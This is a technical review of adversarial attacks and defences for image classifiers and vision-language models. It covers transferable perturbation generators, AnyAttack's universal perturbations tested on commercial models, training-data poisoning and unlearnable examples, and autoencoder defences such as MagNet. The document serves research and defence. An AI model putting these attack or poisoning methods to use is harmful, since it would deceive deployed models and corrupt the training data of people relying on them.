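A generator can learn to fool unseen classifiers without the source classifier's training images. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer et al., 2019) trained generators on about 80,000 paintings or 50,000 comics, with an ImageNet classifier as the source. With Inception-v3 as the source and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the paintings generator fooled three unseen ImageNet classifiers on 98.9% to 99.8% of photographs. A generator trained on ImageNet photographs fooled them on 97.5% to 99.1%.

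Part of this success comes from a relativistic loss. It is computed from softmax(a′ − a), where a and a′ are the classifier's logits for the clean and changed images, while the ordinary loss is computed from softmax(a′). Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 8 for the correct class and 2 for the only other class. Before the generator has changed anything, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the correct logit has a size of only 0.0025, because the classifier is already confident. The relativistic gradient has a size of 0.5, because a′ − a is zero for both classes, so the generator gets a much stronger training signal. With ResNet-152 as the source, switching to this loss raised fooling rates on four unseen classifiers by 7 to 9 points.

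The attacker still needs a suitable source classifier. When Naseer and colleagues replaced the ImageNet source with a network trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, their fooling rates on ImageNet classifiers fell to between 20.5% and 48.5% with perturbations limited to 10/255. Random noise of the same size changed 17.1% to 23.6% of predictions.

*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) reports similar transfer between image sources for detectors of AI-generated pictures. Its attack network, Tricker, was trained on pictures from some image generators and usually also reduced detection of pictures from a generator left out of training. The detector was the same in training and testing, so this shows transfer to new images but not to a new detector.

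Naseer and colleagues found that blurring the generator's output slightly before clipping it to the limit helps against hardened classifiers. On three classifiers hardened with adversarial examples made on other networks, the blur raised the paintings generator's average fooling rate from 69.6% to 81.7%. On three ordinary classifiers, it lowered the rate from 99.5% to 96.6%. They also stopped training early for the hardened targets, because longer training made transfer to them worse. An attacker would need a hardened classifier of their own to choose the stopping point and the amount of blur, so 81.7% is somewhat optimistic. The smoothed results for comics aren't usable, because the three figures for hardened classifiers are identical to those of a per-image attack in the same table, which looks like a copying error.

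Dong and colleagues instead simulated preprocessing during training by adding random noise to each changed image before passing it to the source. The generator therefore had to learn perturbations that still worked after the noise. This raised the prediction-loss network's fooling rate from 58% to 83% on one hardened classifier and from 47% to 80% on another. Replacing the noise with small filtering networks gave no consistent gain.

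The benefit didn't extend to all preprocessing. When Dong and colleagues enlarged each changed image, shrank it and then restored its original size, the fooling rate fell from 93% to 34% on the unseen Inception-ResNet-v2 and from 97% to 54% on the source classifier.

### Vision-language models

Recent work has moved from classifiers to vision-language models, which take both images and text. Many attacks on these models use CLIP as the source. CLIP is a pair of networks that convert images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings.

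Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, built an attack that resembles an autoencoder. CLIP's frozen image encoder converts a target image x into an embedding of 512 numbers, and a trainable decoder converts the embedding into a perturbation δ. Training adds δ to an unrelated image r and adjusts the decoder so that CLIP's embedding of r + δ is close to its embedding of x. The other images in the batch serve as contrast. For target i, the loss is

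−log [ exp(zᵢ · zᵢ′ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ′ / τ) ]

where zᵢ is the embedding of the target, zᵢ′ is the embedding of the changed image meant to imitate it, and the sum runs over all the changed images in the batch. Each changed image therefore has to resemble its own target more than the other changed images do. The temperature τ starts at 1 and falls to 0.07, which puts more weight on the closest rivals.

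This training needs no labels, so Zhang and colleagues could pretrain the decoder on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images from the web. They then fine-tuned it for each task. Perturbations were limited to 16/255. The decoder never receives the image it will alter, so it produces a universal perturbation for each target.

The next table compares AnyAttack with two per-image attacks, SU and SASD-WS. The first three rows average several measures of how well a changed image matches the target image's captions in a search. The last row shows a model's accuracy at judging whether a text fits the target image when it is given the changed image instead.

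| Test | SU | SASD-WS | AnyAttack, CLIP source only | AnyAttack, two more sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption search, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.9% | 19.7% | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| Caption search, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 12.3% | 15.2% | 17.3% | 33.7% |
| Caption search, CLIP ViT-L/14 with larger images | 10.9% | 14.6% | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| Judging image and text | 13.7% | 24.8% | 17.5% | 44.8% |

Most of AnyAttack's lead comes from the two extra source models that Zhang and colleagues added during fine-tuning. With CLIP alone, it narrowly beats SASD-WS on two of the search tests and loses to it on the judging task. SU is the fairer comparison because it uses the same CLIP encoder as its source, whereas SASD-WS uses its own source model. AnyAttack beats SU in every row by about 4 to 5 points, though it also benefited from fine-tuning on the task's data.

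Zhang and colleagues tested only the version with extra sources on commercial models. For 100 target images, they asked each model whether a text was relevant to the changed image and counted "highly" or "partially" relevant as a success. The success rate was 38% for GPT-4o mini and 31% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 28% and 5% for SASD-WS.

*DarkLLM* (2026) later measured AnyAttack's targeted success on image captioning and found much lower rates, between 4% and 8%, for six newer models including GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The drop doesn't show that newer models are harder to attack, because the tasks differ and "partially relevant" is a lenient standard. But the earlier 31% and 38% are a poor guide to how often such an attack makes a model describe the chosen target.

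*DarkLLM* also introduces its own attack, steered by a language model. When any wrong caption counted as a success, the attack succeeded on 19.3% and 19.0% of images in two captioning datasets, slightly more than an existing attack, X-Transfer. *LAMP* (2026) learns universal perturbations for models that accept several images at once, and targets models whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

### Generators compared with per-image attacks

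Researchers often say that generators transfer better than attacks that optimise each image. Naseer et al. and Dong et al. both tested this with equal limits and the same source classifier, Inception-v3. In Naseer et al.'s test, the generator trained on paintings fooled three ordinary classifiers on 99.5% of images on average, against 67.9% for TI-DIM, the best per-image attack they tried. On the three hardened classifiers, the smoothed generator reached 81.7% and TI-DIM 43.8%. The paper describes these as absolute gains of 46.6% and 86.5%, but those figures are relative; the absolute gains are 31.6 and 37.9 percentage points.

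Dong and colleagues' best generator fooled unseen classifiers on an average of 90% of images, compared with 31% for MI-FGSM (iterated FGSM with momentum) and 14% for PGD. PGD fooled the source classifier on 99% of images, so it had fitted its perturbations too closely to that one network. A generator is less able to do this because the same weights must produce perturbations for many images.

The generator's advantage depends on how much each pixel is allowed to change. When Dong and colleagues varied this limit, their generator did poorly at 2, 4 and 6 brightness steps and overtook MI-FGSM on an unseen classifier only above 8. Most transfer studies set the limit at 16, which favours the generator even when the same limit applies to both attacks.

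The comparison also depends on which rival attacks are chosen. Wang and colleagues tested over a hundred attacks at 16/255, nominally with ResNet-50 as the source in most cases. The table gives success rates for four per-image attacks and two generators, one of them Naseer and colleagues' (listed as CDTP). The average covers the source, seven other classifiers and five defences.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained classifier | Average |
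|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM, per image | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM, per image | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 38.3% |
| MEF, per image | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% | 77.5% |
| OPS, per image | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 91.2% |
| CDTP, generator | 99.2% | 38.3% | 42.1% | 69.6% |
| LTP, generator | 99.8% | 53.5% | 41.1% | 75.1% |

Both generators easily beat iterated FGSM and MI-FGSM, the usual baselines in older papers. On average, they do worse than MEF, which searches for perturbations that keep working when slightly altered, and OPS, which applies random transformations and perturbations during the search. The generators match both attacks on VGG-16 but do much worse on the vision transformer. Against the adversarially trained classifier, they barely improve on iterated FGSM.

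Results were similar for targeted attacks, which try to make a classifier output a chosen class. The best generator, M3D, had an average success rate of 46.8%, while the best per-image attack, L2T, averaged 56.6%. Against the adversarially trained classifier, each succeeded on only 0.2% of images.

The generators and per-image attacks may not have used the same source classifier. Wang and colleagues name ResNet-50 in their results for the table's untargeted per-image attacks, but for generators they only state it as the default. One generator, DSVA, trains on features from two other networks. Five of the seven untargeted generators also fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50, their supposed source, though VGG-16 may be easier to fool. Wang and colleagues also warn that comparisons between different categories of attack can mislead, and that many recent per-image attacks gain their strength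 from extra gradient computations.

An attacker can also combine a generator with a gradient search. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes SPARK, a small generator that takes an image to alter and an image to imitate, and refines its perturbation over several passes. The perturbation can be used alone or as the starting point for a gradient search on the image being altered.

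## Can an autoencoder damage a classifier through its training data?

The attack networks described so far alter the images given to a finished classifier, but a similar network can alter the images a classifier learns from. An attacker uses it to add faint noise to a training set, leaves every label correct and passes the set on. A classifier trained on this set does well on the noisy images and badly on ordinary ones.

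Using an autoencoder to damage a classifier through its training data is a kind of data poisoning. Most research on poisoning assumes that an attacker can alter only a few training examples but can change those a lot. Here the attacker alters every example very slightly, which is realistic if the attacker owns the data. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of an organisation that releases internal data for peer review but doesn't want the recipients to build a working model from it.

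### How the noise generator learns

Feng and colleagues use an encoder-decoder g, with weights ξ, that takes a training image x and outputs noise. As in GENADA, a final tanh keeps every change within ε. A second network f, with weights θ, stands in for whatever classifier someone might later train on the data. They call it the imaginary victim. The objective has two levels:

maximise over ξ: Σ L(f_θ*(x), y)

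where θ* minimises over θ: Σ L(f_θ(x + g_ξ(x)), y)

The lower level is ordinary training of the classifier on noisy images, and the upper level measures how badly the trained classifier does on clean ones. Because the clean images contain none of the generator's noise, the generator can do harm only through what the classifier learned in training.

An exact solution would require training a new classifier for every small change to ξ. Feng and colleagues replace the full training run with a single step. From the victim's current weights they compute

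θ′ = θ − α · ∇_θ L(f_θ(x + g_ξ(x)), y)

and then measure the loss of f_θ′ on the clean x. Since θ′ depends on the noise, backpropagation through this step gives the change to ξ that would make the victim's next bit of learning more harmful.

The obvious procedure is to update the two networks in turn, but neither converged when Feng and colleagues tried it. A likely reason is that such a victim learns from noise that keeps changing, whereas a real user would train on one fixed set. They therefore separated the updates:

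1. Start the victim from random weights and train it on noisy images while the generator stays fixed. Save the victim's weights at every step.
2. Go back through the saved weights in order. At each one, compute θ′ and update the generator to raise the loss on clean images.
3. Discard the victim and start again, for 500 rounds.

Saving all those weights takes a lot of memory, so the final version keeps two copies of the generator instead. One copy supplies the noise and stays fixed during a round. The other is updated and replaces the first when the round ends. The idea comes from Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that often uses a slowly changing copy of a network for stability. Although the generator and the victim classifier train side by side, this differs from joint training for robustness because the classifier is discarded afterward.

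### What the noise did

The table gives accuracy on clean test images, averaged over ten runs. Pixels run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Limit ε | Trained on clean images | Trained on noisy images | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32% | 0.25% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28% | 28.77% | 10% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% | 50% |

The CIFAR-10 limit is close to the usual 8/255. The ImageNet test was small, with 2,600 training photographs of bulbuls (songbirds) and jellyfish and only 100 test photographs. Its result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

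The 0.25% accuracy on MNIST is strange because guessing would get about 10%. A classifier that scores so far below chance has learned something about digits but applies it the wrong way round. Feng and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained a linear classifier on the noisy digits. Its weights ran in the opposite direction to those of a classifier trained on clean digits, and it relied too much on the corners of the image, where digits rarely have strokes.

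The damage on MNIST began abruptly once ε passed 0.15. One of the paper's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers pointed out that the classifier withstood the noise at every ε tested when less than 60% of the training images were noisy.

The noise worked on classifiers other than the imaginary victim. On MNIST, it ruined larger and smaller convolutional networks, as well as a random forest and a support vector machine, which aren't neural networks. On CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet pair, it worked on VGG, ResNet and DenseNet classifiers.

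Feng and colleagues could also choose which errors the classifier made. They changed the upper level so that the generator minimises L(f_θ*(x), η(y)), where η replaces each label with another. When η moved every digit up by one, the trained classifier gave the chosen wrong answer for 79.7% of clean test digits and the right answer for 1.48%.

### Noise as a shortcut

During training, the victim can predict each label from the picture or the noise. Feng and colleagues suspected that it relied on the noise, so they tested trained victims on the noise alone. On noise generated from test images, the victims predicted the correct class 95.2% of the time for MNIST, 93.0% for the ImageNet pair and 73.0% for CIFAR-10. The generator never receives a label, so it must recognise each picture's class well enough to add a matching pattern. A victim that learns these patterns can classify the training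 images without using the pictures, but this doesn't work on clean images, which have no pattern.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, measured how easy these patterns are to learn. They fitted a linear classifier to the noise from *Learning to Confuse*, giving each noise pattern the label of the image it was made for, and got 100% training accuracy. The same classifier reached only 49.9% on the clean CIFAR-10 images. Noise from three other methods was as easy or almost as easy to separate, although those methods optimise quite different objectives.

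They then tested whether easy noise was enough by making some without looking at the images. Their program picks a random corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class, scatters points around it, turns each number in a point into an 8 × 8 patch of identical pixels, and scales the result down until it is faint. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise scored 13.54% on clean images, compared with 94.69% after normal training. Without the patches, the usual random cropping and flipping during training made the noise ineffective.

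An autoencoder can do this damage, but it isn't necessary. The synthetic noise took less than three seconds to make for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, while one of the optimised methods took almost eight hours. The same comparison by Yu and colleagues is probably unfair to *Learning to Confuse*. They list 28.77% for it, which would make it clearly weaker than the synthetic noise, but they probably copied that figure from Feng and colleagues, who reported exactly the same number for a much smaller network.

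### Unlearnable examples

Later researchers mostly treat this kind of noise as protection. People who post photographs online may not want a company to train on them, and noise that ruins training would make the photographs useless for that purpose. Huang and colleagues gave such images their usual name in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021). Their method looks like the reverse of an attack:

minimise over δ: min over θ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

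Error-minimising noise and the classifier both reduce the training loss. The idea is that once the noise has brought the loss near zero, the classifier has no errors left to learn from. In practice this noise produces a shortcut too, and Yu and colleagues found that a linear classifier fits it perfectly.

The protection this noise gives depends on what other data the trainer has. Yu and colleagues added the noise to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. A classifier trained on the whole set reached 86.8% accuracy, and one trained only on the clean 20% reached 86.5%. The noisy images added almost nothing, but they did no harm to a trainer who also had clean images of the same classes. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that earlier kinds of noise can slightly improve accuracy in such mixtures, while the noise it introduces lowered accuracy at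 every ratio tested.

The noise does much more damage when it covers all of the trainer's images of a class. When error-minimising noise was added to a single CIFAR-10 class, accuracy fell to 2.4% on that class and stayed at 94.6% on the others. In face recognition, each person is a class. Yu and colleagues added their synthetic noise to the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. The trained network recognised those people in 13.6% of clean photographs, compared with more than 80% for everyone else. The noise protects a person much less if clean photographs of them are already online.

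### Removing the noise

Adversarial training is a natural reply. If the noise moved a clean image x by at most ε, then x still lies within ε of the noisy image x̃, and so

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x̃ + δ), y) ≥ L(f(x), y)

Adversarial training reduces the left side, which limits how large the loss on the clean image can be. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved a more general version of this result and found that adversarial training recovers much of the lost accuracy. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) countered this defense with noise that reduces the adversarial training loss itself, so that the classifier still learns the shortcut.

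Compression takes far less computation. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) converted noisy images to greyscale or saved them as low-quality JPEGs before training. Greyscale merges the three colour channels, which removes noise made of smooth tints, while JPEG discards fine detail and the noise within it. This restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to an average of 81.73% across twelve kinds of noise, including that of *Learning to Confuse*.

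A trainer can also clean the training set with an autoencoder. In 2024, a different group led by a researcher named Yu did this with a rate-limited VAE, in which the Kullback-Leibler penalty limits the rate, or how much information the code carries about an image. A tight limit acts like a narrow bottleneck and tends to remove faint noise. But a pattern shared by a whole class takes few bits to store, so some of it could get through. The method therefore also learns an embedding for each class and uses it to predict the noise, which the trainer can then subtract.

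In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent comparison, testing seven defences, but not the VAE, against twelve earlier kinds of noise and their own, DUNE. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column is for a cleaning method based on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps.

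| Noise in the training set | No defence | Adversarial training | Greyscale | JPEG | Diffusion cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18.3% | 69.7% | 89.1% | 78.9% | 82.1% |
| Robust error-minimising | 25.8% | 59.1% | 66.2% | 81.0% | 82.1% |
| Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | 22.7% | 81.2% | 67.8% | 79.5% | 84.6% |
| CUDA | 25.5% | 49.3% | 22.9% | 43.3% | 34.2% |
| DUNE | 13.3% | 25.0% | 10.2% | 28.9% | 57.5% |

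JPEG compression brought accuracy to between 78.9% and 81.6% for eleven of the twelve earlier kinds of noise. Because these scores are so close together, they are probably limited by the detail JPEG destroys rather than by leftover noise. The exception is CUDA, which applies convolution filters to the images instead of adding a pattern. COIN, a defence designed for CUDA, restored accuracy to 72.0%.

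Wang and colleagues rank the methods by average accuracy over all seven defences, but a trainer needs only one defence that works. The earlier methods look much worse by that standard, because the best defence restored accuracy to between 82% and 90% for every earlier kind of noise except CUDA.

### Whether the protection lasts

Owners of protected images are in a worse position than someone attacking a finished classifier. They can't change the copies that others have downloaded, so the protection has to hold against any defence a trainer might try later, including ones that haven't been invented yet. Some researchers look for guarantees instead of test results. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes one method that derives a certified upper bound on the accuracy a trained model can reach.

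DUNE is by far the strongest noise in the comparison. It combines two changes, each optimised against five pretrained classifiers. The first is fine noise, made with PGD, that moves each image towards a wrong class, always the one three places after the true class in the list. The second is a small shift in red, green and blue, found by a separate search and applied to all the images of a class. JPEG removes much of the fine noise but leaves the colour shift. Part of DUNE's advantage may come from a larger perturbation, because the 8/255 limit applies only to the fine noise. The colour shift is added on top and is limited by measures of visual similarity.

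A trainer who knows about the colour shift can also easily undo it. When Wang and colleagues normalised each image's colour channels before applying JPEG, accuracy rose to 68.0%, from 28.9% with JPEG alone. That is well below the 80 to 90% they report for clean training, so DUNE still has some effect.

All these tests used classifiers trained from random weights, but most people now take a network already trained on a large collection and fine-tune it on their own images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that this alone defeats much of the protection. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise scored 16.4%, but one pretrained on ImageNet scored 61.8%. For another method, TUE, the score rose from 10.7% to 82.7%, close to the 84.1% that the pretrained network reached on clean images. A pretrained network can already recognise shapes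 and textures, so it relies less on shortcuts. When Li and colleagues replaced its layers one by one with random ones, the accuracy steadily fell again. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) found that existing methods also fail on models trained for several tasks at once.

Li and colleagues' answer, BAIT, again uses an encoder-decoder and a two-level objective much like those of *Learning to Confuse*. The lower level trains a pretrained classifier on images that carry their own class's noise. The upper level adds the noise of class j to an image of class i and trains the generator to make the classifier label the image as j. The noise therefore has to override the network's existing recognition of the image. With BAIT, the pretrained ResNet-18 scored 14.4%. JPEG compression raised this to only 27.5% at quality 20 and to 68.1% at quality 10, where clean images gave just 74.0%.

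BAIT averages its noise so that every image in a class carries the same pattern. Yu and colleagues warned against shared patterns in 2021. A trainer who has one original photograph and its protected copy can subtract the original from the copy to get the pattern, then remove it from the rest of the class.

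## How does an autoencoder learn to clean an attacked input?

A cleaning autoencoder reconstructs every image, attacked or not, and passes the result to a target classifier that has already been trained. The classifier's weights don't change, so adding the autoencoder doesn't require retraining the classifier.

### The surface of natural inputs

Most arrangements of 784 pixel values look like static. The few that look like handwritten digits differ in a limited number of ways, such as slant and stroke thickness. Researchers therefore picture natural images as lying near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. An attack changes pixels in combinations that handwriting doesn't produce, which pushes the image off the surface. The classifier learned only from images near the surface, so its answers elsewhere are unreliable. An autoencoder trained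 on natural images mostly produces outputs near the surface, so it should move the attacked image back toward it.

Suppose that images have two pixels and that in natural images both pixels are equal. Natural images then lie on a line. An attack moves the image (0.50, 0.50) to (0.56, 0.48), and a perfect cleaner returns the nearest point on the line, (0.52, 0.52). This removes the part of the perturbation perpendicular to the line and keeps the part along it. If natural images with 784 pixels lay on a flat 32-dimensional surface, the cleaner would keep only about 32/784, or 4%, of a random perturbation's squared length. But an attacker's perturbation isn't random, and much more of it may run along the surface.

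For their version of this defence, *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) assume that some function can measure how far an input is from the surface, and that some function can move an input closer to the surface without visibly changing the input. They admit that their good results might only mean that the attacks they tried were too weak.

The argument also depends on the nearest natural image belonging to the same class as the original, which is doubtful for a 4 that already looks rather like a 9. The autoencoder must also work on inputs that are off the surface, but training on clean images alone never gives it any. Denoising autoencoders partly solve this second problem. *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal, 2018) describes what such a network learns as a field of arrows pointing from corrupted inputs towards the surface.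 The arrows are only reliable for the kinds of corruption used in training.

### MagNet

MagNet trains its autoencoders on clean images, using ordinary reconstruction error as the loss. It needs neither adversarial examples nor the classifier's gradients. One autoencoder, the reformer, cleans the input. Others, the detectors, reject inputs that are too far from the surface formed by clean images to repair.

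The simpler kind of detector measures the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖. The autoencoder should reproduce a natural image nearly unchanged, so a large error suggests an attack. Meng and Chen set the error threshold using clean images held out from training. On MNIST, they allowed each detector to reject at most 0.1% of these images.

Some attacked images have a small reconstruction error, so the other kind of detector compares the classifier's probabilities for x with those for AE(x). These should barely differ for a natural image, but if the classifier is very confident, they can also be close for an attacked one. For example, if the logits of two classes are 20 and 5 before cleaning and 12 and 8 after it, softmax gives the first class a probability of more than 99.99% before cleaning and 98.2% after. Dividing the logits by 10 before applying softmax changes these probabilities to 81.8%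 and 59.9%, which makes the difference much easier to detect. MagNet uses two such detectors on CIFAR-10, with divisors of 10 and 40.

The networks have only three filters in each hidden layer. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder doesn't shrink the image, so it has no bottleneck. Meng and Chen instead trained it to remove faint random noise.

The next table gives their results under oblivious attack. They call these attacks "blackbox", although the attacker has the classifier's weights and lacks only the defence's. The DeepFool attack repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and L0 is the number of pixels changed.

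| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.1% | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| FGSM (ε = 0.01 on MNIST, 0.025 on CIFAR-10) | 91.1% | 100.0% | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

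MagNet appears to do better on attacked CIFAR-10 images than on clean ones because Meng and Chen count a rejected adversarial example as a success. A figure of 99.9% can therefore include images that MagNet rejected and didn't restore. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, which may explain much of the fall in accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%. The three CIFAR-10 detectors could together reject up to 2.5% of clean images. When Meng and Chen used other autoencoders without detectors, accuracy on clean images was about 89%.

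The reformer and the detectors work best against attacks of different strengths. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting, which controls how far the wrong class must lead before the attack stops. At low confidence, the image is just across the decision boundary, and the reformer's slight correction moves it back. At high confidence, the perturbation is larger, and the detectors catch it. At intermediate confidence, both are less effective, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 dips but stays above 80%.

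These results hold only for the attacks tested. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) got past MagNet on both datasets with an attack that limits the sum of all the pixel changes. They computed the attack on the undefended classifier, without using any knowledge of MagNet. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* reports that attackers who take the defence into account succeed more than 99% of the time.

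### Training on attacked images

Sahay and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 60,000 clean digits and 60,000 FGSM versions of them with ε = 0.25. The desired output was always the clean digit. Against an attacker unaware of the autoencoder, it raised the classifier's accuracy at that ε from 2.55% to 95.96%.

The autoencoder did less well when the perturbations came from a larger network. For ε from 0 to 0.5, the classifier behind the autoencoder averaged 95.55% accuracy when the attacker used a network with the same architecture as the classifier, but only 78.37% when the attacker used a larger one, even though the larger network's perturbations did slightly less harm to the undefended classifier. The autoencoder had evidently learned to remove the patterns that one architecture produces, rather than everything that lies off the surface.

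### The defence learning network

Both of these methods judge the cleaned image by its pixels alone, while its purpose is to be classified correctly. Nguyen and colleagues added that purpose to the loss in the cleaner they built alongside their attack network. This defence learning network D receives an image x′, which is either a clean image x or an attacked version of it, and minimises

‖x − D(x′)‖₂ − log p_y(D(x′))

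where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class y. The first term keeps the output close to the clean image, and the second is the usual classification loss, applied to the cleaned image. The classifier stays frozen. The loss is close to a mirror image of the one for their attack network, with the output term now rewarding the right answer.

Nguyen and colleagues support the design with a lemma. Let M be the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let M′ be the set that the defended system gets wrong. The lemma assumes that:

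- the adversarial examples produced by the attack all belong to M;
- the cleaner repairs at least some of them;
- every input outside M is still classified correctly after cleaning.

Then M′ is strictly smaller than M. By the last assumption, the defended system makes no mistakes outside M, so M′ lies within M, and the repaired examples belong to M but not to M′.

The proof depends on the last assumption, which amounts to assuming that the cleaner never does any harm. The assumption covers every possible input outside M, including images that no attack has produced yet. The experiments contradict it even for ordinary test digits. The cleaner trained on FGSM lowered accuracy on clean MNIST images from about 99.4% to 96.77%, so at least 2.6% of the test digits went from correctly classified to misclassified. Shrinking M also doesn't necessarily make attacks harder. If the cleaner repaired one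 adversarial example but left another right next to it, M would shrink, but finding an attack would be just as easy.

Nguyen and colleagues trained one cleaner on FGSM examples and another on Carlini-Wagner examples. They did not train one on examples from their own attack network, although the paper presents the attack network and the cleaner as a pair. The table shows accuracy on MNIST. The attacks are oblivious, meaning that the examples were made to fool the original classifier without taking the cleaner into account.

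| Cleaner trained on | Clean images | Old examples from the same attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.77% | 88.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.6% | 95.42% |

Each cleaner was tested only on the kind of attack it was trained on, so these figures don't show whether cleaning works on other kinds. The higher score against Carlini-Wagner may not reflect better cleaning. That attack stops just past the decision boundary, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that any slightly different boundary would make its existing examples fail. Neither cleaner remains effective when the attacker recomputes the examples on the defended system.

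### Bottlenecks, blur and U-Nets

A bottleneck removes perturbations because the code is too small to hold them, but a small code also loses other information about the image. Sahay and colleagues measured this by giving a classifier the code instead of the image. Against L2 attacks, a code of 80 numbers gave an average accuracy of 76.83%, compared with 69.12% for a code of 20, which had lost features the classifier needed. In another of their tests, codes of more than 80 numbers did slightly worse because they kept more of the perturbation.

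On small images, a mild bottleneck reduces accuracy little, if at all. In *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) placed an ordinary convolutional autoencoder in front of two classifiers. Accuracy on clean images rose from 98.23% to 98.33% on MNIST and fell from 89.67% to 88.32% on CIFAR-10.

Large photographs are much harder to clean. Fur, leaves and lettering contain detail that varies independently from place to place. A small code can't record it all, so the decoder blurs it, as Baluja and Fischer's autoencoding networks did. When Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, put a convolutional denoising autoencoder in front of the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, the classifier's accuracy on clean photographs fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

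They replaced the autoencoder with a U-Net to keep the fine detail. The U-Net estimates the perturbation and subtracts the estimate from the input instead of redrawing the image, so an estimate of zero leaves a clean image unchanged. Accuracy on clean photographs was 75.3% with the U-Net.

### Error amplification

The U-Net solved the blur problem but hardly helped against attacks computed on Inception-v3. In the next table, pixel error is the average distance between the cleaner's output and the clean original, and ε is measured in brightness steps out of 255.

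| Cleaner | Pixel error, ε = 4 | Pixel error, ε = 16 | Accuracy, ε = 4 | Accuracy, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0177 | 0.0437 | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Bottleneck autoencoder | 0.0359 | 0.0360 | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| U-Net | 0.0140 | 0.0164 | 20.0% | 13.8% |

Pixel error is a poor guide to whether the classifier will get the image right. At ε = 16, the U-Net removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell slightly. At ε = 4, accuracy more than tripled even though the autoencoder's output was twice as far from the original as the attacked image was.

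Liao and colleagues looked for the reason inside the classifier. For each layer l they computed

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where f_l(x) is the layer's output for the clean image and f_l(x̂) its output for the cleaned one. E_l is therefore the relative error at that layer. For images cleaned by the U-Net, it was small at the pixels and grew from layer to layer. By the top layer, it was almost as large as for images that hadn't been cleaned at all. Random noise grew far less.

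They call this error amplification. If every layer enlarged the relative error by a fifth, 20 layers would multiply it by 38. Random noise isn't amplified this way because its effects mostly cancel out, as they did for the linear classifier in the first section. The U-Net leaves behind a fainter version of the attacker's pattern, which still points in the directions that the classifier amplifies. The bottleneck autoencoder probably did better because it destroyed the pattern along with the detail.

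### The guided denoiser

Since the damage occurs in the upper layers, Liao and colleagues measured the loss there. Their high-level representation guided denoiser is the same U-Net, trained to minimise

‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

for a high layer l of the frozen classifier. A training step passes the clean image and the cleaned image through the classifier, compares the two outputs at layer l, and sends the gradient back through the classifier to the denoiser. One version compares the features of the last convolutional layer, and another compares the logits. Neither needs labels. A third version uses the classification loss on the cleaned image, much like the defence learning network without its pixel term. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes the same three versions.

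For training, Liao and colleagues made 210,000 attacked images from 30,000 ImageNet photographs. They used FGSM and an iterated version of it against three classifiers, separately and together, with ε between 1 and 16. The table shows accuracy under oblivious attack. The attacks in the middle columns were aimed at Inception-v3, which they had also used to make the training images. Those in the last column were computed on Inception-v4, which they had not used in training.

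| Defence | Clean images | Inception-v3, ε = 4 | Inception-v3, ε = 16 | Inception-v4, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| U-Net, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
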